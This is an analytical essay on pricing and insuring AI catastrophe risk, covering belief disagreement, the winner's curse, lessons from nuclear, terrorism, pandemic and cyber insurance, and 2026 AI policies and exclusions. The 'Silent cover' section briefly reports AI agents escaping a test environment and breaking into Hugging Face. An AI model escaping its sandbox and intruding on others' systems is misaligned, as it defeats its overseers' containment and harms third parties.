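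There is also no standard prior that everyone ought to share. Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2014), in *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs*, note that economics offers little theory of how people form priors, which probably depend on background and experience. They put more weight on mistakes in updating, such as trusting a noisy signal too much. A developer that overrates its own safety tests and an insurer that overrates press reports of AI failures could come to disagree even if they started with the same prior. Different priors and mistakes in updating could each explain why the two camps in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration did not converge.

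### The winner's curse among insurers

Insurers also disagree with one another, which exposes them to the winner's curse. The Winner's Curse GIRO Working Party (2009), a group of British actuaries, calculates its size in a simple auction. Three people bid for a picture worth £63 million, and each is equally likely to bid £62, £63 or £64 million. The highest bid is £0.7 million too high on average. With five bidders, the average overpayment rises to £0.9 million. With three bidders whose bids range from £61 to £65 million, it is £1.2 million. In insurance, the lowest price wins, so the winner charges too little.

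For AI risks, the estimates could be much further apart. Suppose that a $100 million policy has a 1 percent chance of a claim, and that each of three insurers is equally likely to estimate the chance at 0.1, 1 or 10 percent. Each quotes a premium equal to its estimate of the expected loss, and the buyer takes the cheapest quote if it is at most $1.4 million. In 70 percent of cases, at least one insurer makes the low estimate and sells the policy for $100,000, a tenth of the expected loss. On average, insurers collect about $340,000 for each policy sold, against expected claims of $1 million.

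Insurers can correct for the winner's curse by quoting more than their estimates imply. If all three multiply their quotes by the same factor, they break even only if that factor is ten. An insurer with a low estimate then charges $1 million, which is the right price, but the others ask for more than the buyer will pay. In the 30 percent of cases when no insurer has a low estimate, the buyer gets no cover. Disagreement among insurers can therefore make cover too cheap if they ignore the winner's curse, and hard to find if they correct for it.

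Wildfire insurance in California provides some evidence that insurers allow for the winner's curse. *How Are Insurance Markets Adapting to Climate Change?* (Boomhower, Fowlie and colleagues, 2024) reconstructs the prices of six large home insurers from regulatory filings. The insurer with the most detailed risk data raised its prices in line with the cost of covering riskier homes. Insurers with cruder data charged more than that in the riskiest areas or stayed out of them. This would make sense if they feared winning mainly the homes that a better-informed rival had priced higher. Boomhower and colleagues couldn't see which homes each company insured, so they estimated the losses from the curse with a model.

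The differences between insurers persist even when data are plentiful. Cosconati, Xin and colleagues (2026) found in *Competing under Information Heterogeneity* that Italian car insurers varied substantially in how precisely they rated risks.

The record for liability insurance, which matters more for AI, is less clear. Some insurers cut their prices for general liability cover excessively in the early 1980s. *Crises in Medical Malpractice Insurance* (2014) explains that this could reflect either the winner's curse or excessive risk-taking by insurers with little reason to stay solvent. *Price Cutting in Liability Insurance Markets* (Harrington and Danzon, 1994) tested both explanations using insurers' later revisions to their loss forecasts. The evidence fitted excessive risk-taking but not differences in information. It also suggested that changes in the pattern of losses had caused large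 forecasting errors across the industry. An insurer can't protect itself against such errors by correcting for the winner's curse, because its rivals have made them too.

The California results suggest that an AI developer should show its test records to every insurer that might bid. If it shows them to only one, the others have good reason to quote high prices or not bid, which leaves the informed insurer with little competition.

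### How caution can stop trade

The insurers and traders above each used a single probability. In 1992 the economists James Dow and Sérgio Werlang studied an investor who instead judges every position by the worst probability in a range, as the buyers do in the model by Birghila and colleagues.

Suppose a contract pays $100 million if a defined AI catastrophe occurs, and an investor with nothing else at stake puts the chance between 0.1 and 1 percent. If the investor judges each trade by its worst case, they would pay at most $100,000 for the contract, which is its expected payout at a 0.1 percent chance. They would sell it for no less than $1 million, its expected payout at a 1 percent chance. At any price in between, they would not trade. An investor who was sure the chance was 0.55 percent would buy at any price below $550,000 and sell at any price above it.

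A developer that would suffer the $100 million loss, by contrast, would pay $1 million for the contract, because that is its expected loss without cover at the highest probability in its range. It would pay somewhat more if it were also risk-averse. An equally cautious insurer with the same range of probabilities would accept $1 million. Caution therefore discourages bets much more than insurance, unless the insurer's range extends well above the buyer's. If the insurer thought the chance might be as high as 5 percent, it would ask for $5 million and the developer would refuse.

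Billot, Chateauneuf and colleagues (1999), in *Sharing Beliefs*, extended this to whole markets. They assumed that everyone is risk-averse and judges each arrangement by the worst probability in their range. An arrangement is efficient if no other would make someone better off without making anyone else worse off. They proved that full insurance, with nobody bearing any risk, is efficient exactly when at least one probability lies within everyone's range. If one party's range is 0.1 to 1 percent and another's is 0.5 to 5 percent, the ranges overlap, so the two won't bet against each other. If the first range stopped at 0.4 percent, they would bet. Billot and colleagues describe people whose ranges differ but overlap as in a grey area between agreeing and disagreeing.

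The theorem also assumes no aggregate risk, meaning the parties' total wealth is the same whatever happens. This might hold for a lawsuit that decides which of two AI companies must pay a fixed bill. But an AI catastrophe destroys wealth, so the assumption fails and no contract could leave everyone unaffected. The theorem can help explain why people with vague beliefs seldom bet, but it doesn't show who should bear the losses from a catastrophe.

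### Is trade caused by disagreement a good thing?

Economists normally approve of a trade that both sides want, since each must expect to be better off. Brunnermeier and colleagues use a bet about a pillow to show why this reasoning is less convincing when the two sides disagree. Joe is 90 percent sure that the pillow has a natural filling, and Bob is 90 percent sure that it doesn't. They bet $100. To settle the bet they have to cut the pillow open, and the winner must spend $50 on a new one. Each expects to gain $35, but whoever is right, the two of them together lose the $50 it takes to replace the pillow, since the $100 only moves from one to the other.

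*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2014) adds a condition to rule out such bets. All the parties must want the trade given their own beliefs, and there must also be a single probability at which they would all want it, even if none of them holds that probability. The pillow bet fails because no probability makes it attractive to both Joe and Bob.

The belief-neutral criterion of Brunnermeier and colleagues applies when an observer knows that someone's beliefs are distorted but not whose. The observer calculates the total welfare of each outcome under each party's probability and every weighted average of those probabilities. One outcome is better than another if its total welfare is higher under all of them. The pillow bet is worse than no bet by this standard because it wastes $50 whichever probability the observer uses.

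Now suppose that a risk-averse developer with $10 billion could owe $5 billion after an AI accident. The developer puts the yearly chance of this at 1 percent and its insurer at 0.1 percent, and they agree on a premium of $30 million for full cover. If both believed the chance was 0.5 percent, the insurer would expect to pay $25 million in claims, and the developer, with the logarithmic utility used earlier, would pay up to about $35 million for cover. Both would still want the contract at $30 million, so it passes the no-betting test. It also does well by the belief-neutral criterion because, ignoring costs, moving the risk from a risk-averse developer to a risk-neutral insurer creates a gain they can share, whatever the probability.

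An investment fund with no stake in the developer also thinks the chance is 1 percent, and buys the same $5 billion contract for $30 million. If the fund is risk-neutral, it gains in expectation only if the true chance is above 0.6 percent, and the insurer gains only if it is below 0.6 percent. No shared probability could make both want the contract, so it fails the no-betting test. By the belief-neutral criterion, the contract only moves money between them if it costs nothing to arrange. It makes things worse if they have to pay lawyers or set aside capital (the equivalent of the ruined pillow), or if the fund is risk-averse, because the fund takes on a risk it didn't have before.

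The developer passes the no-betting test because it is risk-averse. A risk-neutral developer that bought the policy only for the payout would fail as the fund does, even if it had the same liability to insure. If large companies are close to risk-neutral, some real liability insurance might therefore count as betting between a company and its insurer. But victims also gain from the policy if the developer couldn't otherwise pay them, so an observer who included them among the affected parties could judge it much more favourably.

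Costs also make the belief-neutral criterion harder to apply to AI. Suppose that running the $5 billion policy costs $10 million a year. Transferring the risk is worth about $19 million to the developer if the chance of a loss is 1 percent, but only about $2 million if it is 0.1 percent. The policy is then worthwhile by the developer's estimate and wasteful by the insurer's, so the criterion can't settle whether it should be sold. This could happen often when estimates differ tenfold.

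Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues (2013), in *Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs*, consider a stricter test in which each side must also think the trade is good for the other. The $5 billion policy fails this test at any price, because the developer shouldn't pay more than $7 million by the insurer's estimate, and the insurer shouldn't accept less than $50 million by the developer's estimate. The test seems too strict for insurance, since it would reject a policy that protects the developer from ruin merely because the two sides' estimates differ by more than risk aversion can offset.

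The no-betting test has weak points. Gilboa and colleagues assume that the parties agree on a list of possible outcomes, though not on how likely each one is. They show that adding a wonderful but imaginary outcome to the list could make almost any bet pass the test, so someone has to decide which outcomes are really possible. With a new technology, that is part of what the parties dispute. Gilboa and Samuelson, in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity*, also argue that requiring a single shared probability may be too narrow when the parties themselves don't have one.

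The two criteria differ most when an optimistic developer turns down cover. The no-betting test can't favour a policy that the developer doesn't want, but the belief-neutral criterion can, because it disregards preferences based on beliefs that may be distorted. Brunnermeier and colleagues use the latter criterion to defend seat-belt laws in a model where motorists agree on the average accident rate but each believes that accidents happen only to others.

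The same reasoning could apply to AI developers. Suppose ten developers agree that one of them will cause a $1 billion accident, but each is sure it will be another company. A precaution that costs each developer $50 million would prevent the accident, but none takes it. Requiring it would cost $500 million and save $1 billion, and all ten would have to accept this calculation. The argument is weaker for catastrophes, because developers and their critics disagree about how many accidents there will be as well as who will cause them.

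### Insurable interest and the case for speculators

Insurance law in many countries draws a similar line between insurance and betting. A buyer must have an insurable interest, meaning roughly that the buyer would lose something if the insured event happened. Britain's Life Assurance Act of 1774 banned life policies without such an interest, after people had used them to gamble on the deaths of strangers. A developer has an insurable interest in its own liability. The investment fund has no such interest in the developer's liability, but it could often make the same bet through a financial derivative, since the rule applies to insurance contracts.

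The legal rule doesn't depend on the buyer's risk aversion or beliefs, so a risk-neutral developer can buy a policy that fails the no-betting test. The rule is also meant to stop people from profiting by causing the event, a purpose that neither welfare criterion captures. This matters for AI because outsiders can cause some of the losses. Someone who would collect $5 billion if a developer's model helped shut down a power grid would have a strong reason to misuse the model.

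Defenders of speculation reply that it brings in money and information. Speculators do bring in money when they sell protection. An investor who takes on a risk-averse developer's risk does the same job as an insurer and can pass the no-betting test in the same way. Catastrophe bonds raise money from such investors, and the insurable-interest requirement doesn't prevent this because it restricts only the buyer. Speculators who buy protection add no capacity and use up capital that could have supported a developer's policy.

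The argument about information is harder to dismiss. In a model by Brunnermeier and colleagues, one of two traders can pay for information that would help both of them share their risks. If they have the same beliefs, the information is worth twice as much to the pair as to the trader who pays for it, so that trader may not buy it. Disagreement makes the information more valuable to the trader, who expects to profit from it by betting, but less valuable to the pair, because they take larger bets against each other. A little disagreement can therefore help, while a lot leads the trader to buy information that isn't worth its cost to society.

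Excluding speculative buyers also has a drawback because of the winner's curse. If an insurer has won business by underestimating an AI risk, the people best placed to show that its price is too low may be pessimists who would buy cover at that price. An insurable-interest rule keeps them out, which gives the most optimistic insurers more influence on the price. Small bets might supply some of the missing information more safely. A researcher who could win $10,000 by predicting an AI failure would have a reason to study the model but little reason to cause a catastrophe, unlike someone who stood to collect $5 billion.

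## How insurers priced earlier risks that were disputed

Insurers have sold cover against nuclear accidents, terrorism, pandemics and cyberattacks without agreement on how likely the worst cases were. Trout reviewed all four and concluded that insurers price a risk competently once they recognize it, even if its probability is uncertain, but fail badly when a risk hasn't occurred to them. If so, insurers should be able to price AI catastrophes competently, since they already know that AI might cause one. But the cases seem to support a weaker conclusion, because insurers that recognized a disputed risk did well largely by covering very little of it.

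### Nuclear power

When American utilities considered building reactors in the 1950s, no commercial plant had run long enough to show how often one would fail. The utilities wouldn't go ahead without affordable liability insurance, and according to Wood (1981), in *Nuclear Liability After Three Mile Island*, private insurers would provide only $60 million of it. That was too little for the utilities, though it was a lot for insurers to risk on one accident. In *Risk Assessment and Nuclear Insurance*, Deitchman and King (1976), both from an insurance brokerage, called the capacity that insurers committed to nuclear power unprecedented.

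Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to make sure victims of nuclear accidents could collect compensation and to remove a barrier to private investment, according to *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021). The Act capped liability at $560 million per accident, and the government agreed to cover the $500 million that insurers would not.

Reactor owners have since taken over most of the government's role. The table shows who pays, using February 2025 figures from the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025).

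| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Primary | Private insurers | $500 million per site |
| Secondary | Owners of all 95 large reactors, in equal shares | Up to $158 million per reactor, or $15.0 billion in total |
| Surcharge | The same owners | Up to 5% more, which brings the total to $16.3 billion |
| Anything above that | Congress decides | No set amount or source of funds |

Reactor owners' payments are retrospective premiums, which they owe only after an accident. If an accident caused $10 billion of damage, insurers would pay the first $500 million and the owners would pay $100 million per reactor. Because owners don't have to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor each year, victims might wait more than four years for full payment.

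Private insurers therefore carry about 3 percent of the $16.3 billion. Trout notes that, adjusted for inflation, they have not substantially raised their maximum since 1957. All other property and liability policies in the United States exclude nuclear accidents. The liability cover has had only one serious test, the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, which led to payments of about $71 million.

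### Reading a probability from a nuclear premium

Trout's best evidence that insurers priced risk well is a 1981 study that used nuclear premiums to infer how likely insurers thought an accident was. The premiums implied about one serious accident every 400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). The government's 1975 Reactor Safety Study, known as the Rasmussen report, had put the chance of a core melting at 1 in 20,000. Trout adds that a 1992 review of actual events showed the insurers' estimate to be more accurate than the government's, but the original documents only partly support this claim.

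The 1981 study is by Chernick, Fairley and colleagues (1981), in *Design, Costs, and Acceptability of an Electric Utility Self-Insurance Pool*. They wanted to price insurance for an accident that permanently closes a reactor and makes it costlier to dismantle, so they looked at what insurers already charged for similar events. Leaving out some adjustments, their formula is

probability = premium × (1 − expense share) × share of losses from the largest accidents ÷ policy limit

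In 1981, insurers charged between $1 million and $1.75 million a year to cover a reactor for up to $300 million of property damage. Chernick and colleagues used these premiums to estimate the annual chance of an accident that would use up the whole limit. A premium of $1.4 million, for example, leaves $980,000 after removing 30 percent for expenses. They estimated that such accidents accounted for 75 percent of losses, or $735,000. Dividing that by $300 million gives an annual chance of about 1 in 408. After adjusting for factors such as investment income and repeating the calculation with liability premiums, they settled on about 1 in 400, with extremes of 1 in 750 and 1 in 200.

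These premiums date from after Three Mile Island, so they did not forecast it. By early 1981, large American reactors of the standard type had run for 416 reactor-years and had one such accident, so an insurer could have arrived at 1 in 400 from that record alone. The 75 percent in the formula also came mostly from the losses at Three Mile Island.

Wood describes an earlier estimate that is a fairer test, from evidence that Herbert Denenberg, a Pennsylvania insurance commissioner, gave in 1973 at a licensing hearing for the Three Mile Island plant. Insurers then charged $1,000 for each million dollars of liability cover above $40 million, and about 58 percent of that was available to pay claims. This implied a chance of about 1 in 1,700 per reactor-year that claims would exceed $40 million. Wood puts the damage claims from the Three Mile Island accident at $25 million, and the same method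 gives a chance of about 1 in 1,060 per reactor-year for an accident of that cost. The accident came after about 500 reactor-years, so the insurers' prices were, if anything, too low. The Reactor Safety Study implied that an accident of that cost would happen only once in 33,000 reactor-years. One accident is weak evidence, but it favours the insurers' estimate over the study's.

These figures may not show what anyone believed the chance was. As Wood points out, insurers that accepted such a premium were only betting that the chance was below 1 in 1,700, and could have believed it was far lower. The manager of the nuclear insurance pools had said that no company would tie up its resources for less than $1,000 per million dollars of cover. If that was the minimum fee, an insurer that put the chance at one in a million would have charged the same.

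The cost of capital creates the same problem. Chernick and colleagues assumed that the premiums included no charge for bearing risk, except what might be in the 30 percent for expenses, because American insurers could lose at most $230 million in one accident after foreign reinsurance. That was less than 1 percent of the net worth of the companies they looked at. But if half of the money set aside for losses was a charge for capital, the implied probability falls from 1 in 400 to 1 in 800. Capital would have to account for 98 percent of that money to bring the estimate down to 1 in 20,000, which seems implausible for a loss so small relative to the insurers.

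For AI, the method could greatly overestimate the probability of a catastrophe. The $2 billion policy described earlier cost $220 million a year when the probability was 1 percent, because the insurer had to hold capital against the whole limit. Someone who divided the premium by the limit would conclude that the insurer put the annual probability at 11 percent.

The 1 in 400 and the 1 in 20,000 also refer to different events. Property insurers pay for damage to the plant, whereas the Reactor Safety Study covered core melts and releases of radioactivity. Chernick and colleagues offered four possible explanations for the gap but did not choose among them: the official estimate was biased, the events differed, the two groups relied on different information, or their own formula left something out.

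*Status Report on Changes in the Probability of a Core Damage Accident* (Taylor, 1992) does not settle the matter either, because it never mentions insurers. The comparison with insurers is Trout's. The report describes a programme in which Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff estimated the chance that each reactor mishap would have gone on to damage the core, then added up the estimates by year. The yearly total fell substantially after the 1970s. Taylor was confident of the trend but warned of "large uncertainties" in the absolute level, and the staff had yet to find out whether such mishaps could be used to estimate the industry's actual risk.

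However, American reactors have run for roughly 4,500 reactor-years since 1981 without an accident like Three Mile Island. A rate of 1 in 400 per reactor-year would have produced about 11 such accidents, and a rate of 1 in 20,000 would probably have produced none. Taylor credits better equipment, training and oversight after 1979 for much of the early improvement, so insurers may have been about right for the reactors of the 1970s and much too pessimistic afterwards.

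Frontier AI resembles nuclear power in having few operators, few accidents to learn from and a small chance of enormous harm. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, argues that frontier AI's risks look as large and uncertain as those of nuclear power did at the start. The nuclear insurers' pool sends engineers to inspect each plant and adds surcharges that seem to track other measures of safety. Inspections of AI developers could go out of date sooner, because a developer may replace its model within a year, while a reactor changes little in that time.

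### Terrorism

Before September 11, 2001, American insurers included terrorism in standard commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, then the most expensive event in insurance history. They and their reinsurers responded by excluding terrorism or raising prices steeply. At Chicago's O'Hare Airport, the price per dollar of cover rose more than 275-fold. That increase was too large to reflect only a higher estimated chance of attack. The old price had been close to zero, and insurers now had less capital and wanted more for risking it.

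Insurers knew about terrorism but underestimated how large an attack could be, a common mistake with recognized risks. Trout classes terrorism as a risk that they had failed to imagine, but British insurers had stopped including it in commercial policies at the start of 1993, after a bomb destroyed the Baltic Exchange in London. The government and the industry set up a reinsurance pool with a state guarantee, and the pool has since paid more than £600 million in claims without calling on the guarantee. American insurers had also paid for attacks that cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

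Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in 2002. It requires insurers to offer terrorism cover to commercial customers, who may decline it. The government shares the losses if the Treasury certifies an attack and insured losses exceed a trigger, which Congress raised in stages to $200 million. Under the terms that it extended in 2019, the sharing works as follows:

1. Each insurer bears its own losses up to a deductible, equal to 20 percent of its previous year's premiums in the lines of business that the Act covers.
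2. The government pays 80 percent of the losses above the deductible, and the insurer pays the other 20 percent.
3. Once total losses reach $100 billion in a year, neither has to pay any more.
4. The Treasury can recover its payments afterwards, and in some cases must, through surcharges on commercial policies.

Suppose an insurer with $1 billion of these premiums suffers $700 million of terrorism losses. It pays the first $200 million and a fifth of the remaining $500 million, for a total of $300 million. The government pays $400 million.

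The government charges nothing for this in advance, so it has never had to price its own share. An insurer still has to price the part it keeps, but it can estimate how much it could lose. The Act therefore restored the market without settling the dispute about probability. Trout reports that companies now sell models of terrorism risk, and underwriters have little confidence in them but think they are better than nothing.

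The Act's cap is also less than half the cost of the attack on nuclear plants in the Treasury's exercise. Insurers may exclude nuclear, biological and chemical attacks if the rest of the policy excludes the same causes, and those are among the attacks that people most fear AI could assist.

In both terrorism and AI misuse, attackers look for the weakest target, so past frequencies are a poor guide to future ones. The insurance policies are even more alike, because in 2001 insurers covered terrorism without charging for it, much as they now cover most of the risks from AI agents.

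### Pandemics

COVID-19 affected several kinds of insurance very differently. Trout finds that life insurers coped fairly well. They had modelled pandemics from records of past epidemics, and the European Union's solvency rules already required them to hold capital against a pandemic.

Life insurers were also somewhat lucky that COVID-19 mostly killed old people, who tend to have less life insurance. The European rules require enough capital for a year in which an extra 1.5 of every 1,000 policyholders die, and COVID-19 killed about 1 in every 1,000 Americans in 2020. A disease that killed as many people of working age would have cost life insurers far more. A pathogen designed with the help of AI might kill many young people, so models based on past epidemics could understate this risk even though life insurers recognize it.

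Business-interruption insurance, which replaces income when a company has to stop work, did much worse. Insurers had not foreseen long lockdowns or the supply failures that followed. Many believed their policies excluded pandemics, but some courts disagreed.

These insurers had evidently thought of pandemics, because they believed their policies excluded them. Many American property policies had excluded viruses since 2006. These insurers misjudged both the effect of a lockdown and how a court would read their wording. The same could happen with AI. If a model disables a factory, the parties could dispute whether the cause was a cyberattack, a defective product or a professional error, and each could fall under a different policy with its own exclusions.

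Cyber insurers also paid claims because of the pandemic. Employees began working from home on systems that nobody had secured for remote work, and criminals exploited frightened people who were waiting for official advice. An AI catastrophe could likewise lead to claims under policies that seem unrelated to AI.

### Cyberattacks

Trout judges cyber insurance mainly by its loss ratio, the share of premiums that insurers pay out in claims. Insurers usually aim for 40 to 60 percent. In 2017, the year of the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks, the American cyber industry's ratio was 32.4 percent, lower than in earlier years. Few insurers that write the largest and most complex policies had ratios above 100 percent between 2015 and 2017, and those rarely exceeded 130 percent. The CrowdStrike outage of 2024 cost insurers between $400 million and $1.5 billion and didn't lead to large price rises. Trout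 concludes that the industry had priced in all three events.

NotPetya is weak support for this. It cost insurers about $3 billion, but much of that fell on property policies, so it would not count in the loss ratio for cyber insurance. The drug company Merck alone claimed $1.4 billion from its property insurers. They refused to pay, arguing that the attack was an act of war because Western governments had blamed Russia for it. New Jersey courts rejected the argument, and the remaining insurers settled in 2024. Since the attack, Lloyd's of London has told its underwriters that their cyber policies must exclude some losses from state-backed attacks. Cyber policies also commonly exclude failures of infrastructure, such as the power grid.

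Cyber insurers' loss ratios rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, and insurers raised their prices in response. Trout attributes the rise to the pandemic and counts it as a failure to foresee pandemics, not a failure to price cyber risk. That seems too generous, because many of the claims were for ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment. WannaCry was also ransomware, so insurers had known about the method for years. Insurers recovered because cyber policies usually last a year, so they could soon charge more and require better security.

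A more basic problem is that loss ratios in ordinary years provide almost no information about catastrophes. A 2023 estimate put American insured losses from a 1-in-250-year cyber event at $30 billion. If insurers charged nothing for the risk of such an event, they would still have a 96 percent chance of going a decade without one, and their loss ratios would look excellent. A low ratio could mean that insurers are building up money for a catastrophe, or merely that they are overcharging to cover small claims.

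In a 2025 paper, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff used the history of cyber insurance to question whether insurers could regulate AI developers. According to Trout's summary of their evidence, cyber insurers set prices mostly from easily checked facts, such as a company's size and industry, and have struggled to judge the quality of its security. An insurer can have the right average price for 1,000 hospitals without knowing which ones will be attacked. The insurer can be profitable, but a hospital that improves its security may not get a lower premium.

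Trout accepts much of this but replies that crude prices still discourage risky activity, since a company pays more if it does more business, and that insurers can require particular precautions before selling a policy. Many cyber insurers, for example, require customers to use a second proof of identity when they log in. Requiring a precaution works when everyone agrees that it is cheap and helps. For frontier AI, experts still dispute which precautions would prevent a catastrophe, so an insurer would have more trouble deciding what to require.

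Cyber is the most like AI of the four risks. Both involve software that changes constantly, attackers who adapt, and thousands of customers who depend on the same few suppliers. The cyber record is therefore the most relevant to everyday AI failures, which produce enough claims for insurers to correct their prices. But insurers have not yet had to pay for a cyber catastrophe on the scale of their own worst-case estimates, so no one can tell from the record whether they have priced one correctly.

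### Good pricing or small exposure

How insurers fared financially in these events depended heavily on how much of the loss they had agreed to cover. The table compares the insured loss with the total loss. The Fukushima row applies current American rules to a hypothetical accident that costs as much as the 2011 accident in Japan.

| Event | Approximate total loss | Paid by private insurers |
|---|---|---|
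| Cleaning up Three Mile Island | $1 billion (1981 estimate) | $300 million, the policy limit |
| September 11 attacks | $80 billion to $150 billion, depending on the estimate | $32.5 billion |
| CrowdStrike outage | Tens of billions of dollars | $0.4 billion to $1.5 billion |
| Public damage from an accident like Fukushima in the United States | Over $90 billion | $0.5 billion |

Insurers paid the most, and probably the largest share of the losses, in the one case where they had neither charged for the risk nor set a separate limit on it. In the other cases, a limit or an exclusion would have protected them even if their probability estimates had been wrong by a factor of ten. Trout acknowledges that careful terms explain part of cyber insurers' profits and that limits protect nuclear insurers from the worst accidents. This weakens his conclusion more than he allows, because an insurer that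 can lose only $500 million on a $90 billion accident has not shown that it can price the accident.

Loss ratios also exist only for cover that insurers sell. The SolarWinds attack of 2020, a serious breach of American government networks, hardly affected cyber insurers because it was largely uninsured. Insurers tend to stop covering a risk they find too hard to price, as many did with pollution liability in the 1980s, so the available loss ratios come mostly from lines of insurance that succeeded.

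Insurers also misjudged some risks they recognized. They underestimated hurricanes before Andrew and made large forecasting errors in general liability insurance in the early 1980s. These cases fit Trout's rule only if insurers had not imagined losses of that size. But almost any underpriced risk would then count as unimagined, and the rule would no longer predict anything.

Recognizing a risk seems to help insurers survive it. They can limit their exposure, write clearer exclusions and raise prices after a bad year, all without knowing the probability. This suggests that the greatest AI danger to insurers comes from old policies that cover AI losses unintentionally. Once insurers notice that exposure, the earlier cases give them more reason to reduce it than to search for the right price.

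## What AI cover insurers sell and refuse in 2026

Most AI cover in 2026 comes from policies that don't mention AI. They account for more than 90 percent of the AI risks that insurers cover, according to the broker Aon, cited in a Wall Street Journal report from October that Hindustan Times carried as *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. Insurers call this silent cover because the policies neither promise to pay for AI losses nor exclude them. A few insurers also sell policies written for AI, with low limits, and a growing number have obtained the right to exclude AI from their ordinary policies. No insurer seems to sell cover on the scale of a catastrophe.

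### Silent cover

Whether a silent policy pays depends on how the parties describe the loss. Commercial general liability policies, which most businesses carry, cover accidental injury and property damage, along with harms such as defamation. According to National Law Review, if an AI system hurts someone, the insurer may argue that this was not an accident as the policy defines it. Professional liability policies cover mistakes in professional services, and the insurer may argue that relying on a model's output isn't one. Cyber policies usually exclude bodily injury and physical damage, according to Digi24's *Avertismentul Anthropic*.

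In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), an analysis by the British law firm Stewarts, suggests that the victim of such an attack may well be insured, because typical cyber policies cover unauthorised access whoever or whatever the intruder is. The company that runs the agent is less likely to be covered. Its own cyber policy would pay for harm to others only if it covers "system failure" and the facts fit the policy's definition. Its professional liability policy would generally require the victim to allege a wrongful act by the company, which is hard to do if nobody there made an identifiable mistake.

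Insurers have not paid much for AI losses so far. IT-Online's *Reported AI losses understate true risk* (2026) summarizes a report by the insurer Allianz Commercial. Allianz is tracking AI claims worth millions of euros and thinks the known cases could cost the industry about $100 million. AI would not rank among the top 20 causes of loss for commercial insurers. The true figure is probably higher, since insurers may record an AI loss as a cyber or product claim. Insurers are drafting exclusions because they fear future losses.

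### Specialist policies and their limits

Munich Re, a large reinsurer, covers up to $50 million in losses from AI model errors. According to Leung and colleagues, its main AI product has since 2018 backed companies' guarantees to their customers that a model will perform to a stated standard. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup, also offers up to $50 million, and ties its policy to an audit of the buyer's AI agents. Another startup, Armilla, raised its limit to $25 million in January 2026.

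Munich Re's HSB division began selling an AI policy for small businesses in March, according to aicentral's *The coverage gap*. The policy would pay, for example, if a chatbot wrote faulty installation instructions for an appliance and the customer's house flooded.

Established insurers are adding AI to policies they already sell. The Washington think tank CSIS reports in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* that the insurer CFC wrote explicit AI cover into seven product lines in June 2026, and that Beazley's underwriters now ask how a customer governs its AI before they offer terms. Coalition, a cyber insurer, advertises AI cover within its standard cyber policy. Leung and colleagues count 41 of their 55 AI threats as covered by Coalition, including many that involve agents.

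Policy conditions can remove much of this cover. *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*, from the law firm Hunton, notes that some AI policies cover only a model that the buyer has declared, used for its declared purpose. A company that switched models mid-year, or whose agent did something unplanned, might have no cover. Other policies exclude "black-box" systems that the buyer can't explain, which could rule out every large language model if read strictly.

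Two attempts to survey the whole market give opposite impressions. Leung and colleagues found a public position on 461 pairings of a threat with a product or exclusion, and 53 percent of these were offers of cover. But 14 of the 26 products and exclusions they studied are products that advertise AI cover, and they call the result an upper bound. CSIS reproduces a table from the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, that compares 14 AI risks with eight standard kinds of policy and marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. Many of those combinations would probably be excluded for any technology, because an employment policy, for example, isn't expected to pay for a patent dispute.

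In their survey, Leung and colleagues found no product that covers the combined losses when a widely used model fails many customers at once, although a policy might still pay one customer's share. This gap matters more for catastrophes than either total in the survey.

A companion study compared the 55 threats with 3,054 publicly recorded incidents. It found no incidents of model drift, in which a model gets worse as the world changes, yet seven products cover it. Only three cover deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat. Drift seldom makes the news, so the records probably miss it. But insurers may also prefer to cover failures they can measure against a written standard, whether or not those failures hurt people most.

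### The right to exclude AI and its use

Most American commercial insurers use standard policy wording from a unit of the data company Verisk. In January 2026, three optional Verisk clauses became available for general liability policies. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) includes Verisk's own description of them.

| Form | What it excludes if the harm arises out of generative AI |
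|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (such as defamation) |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, in the part of a policy that covers products and completed work |

The phrase "arising out of" is broad. According to Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, a builder who used AI for only one estimate could lose cover for a later claim on that job. If a terrorist made a pathogen with a model's help, the deaths would presumably also arise out of generative AI, and CG 40 47 would remove the developer's general liability cover for them. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader clause that bars claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a policyholder could lose cover because of a claimant's allegation alone. Courts have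 yet to rule on any of these clauses.

Rosanes also traces a widely repeated number to Trades Coverage, a company that sells insurance. It searched state regulators' records and found 4,078 filings of generative AI exclusions up to July 31, 2026, in 49 states and the District of Columbia, of which 2,369 were in force. Rosanes's article, published the following month, was headlined *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026), but Trades Coverage had counted filings, not policies.

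A filing in force lets an insurer use a clause in a given state, but the insurer might attach it to every policy or to none. CSIS reports that more than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026. If 60 insurers each had one form in force in 40 states, there would be 2,400 records, even if no customer had lost any cover.

State commissioners had approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI by April, according to a report in The Information cited by CSIS. There is much less evidence that insurers are using the exclusions. AIG told a regulator that it had no plans to apply its exclusion, and later explained that it adopts Verisk's standard forms automatically. Joe Lam, who helped write the forms at Verisk, told Jergler in July that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. In November, Hunton still described the rollout as limited. In December, Stewarts found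 that few cyber insurers had adopted AI exclusions that would affect a victim like Hugging Face. CSIS's argument that insurers are already regulating AI by withdrawing from it therefore seems premature.

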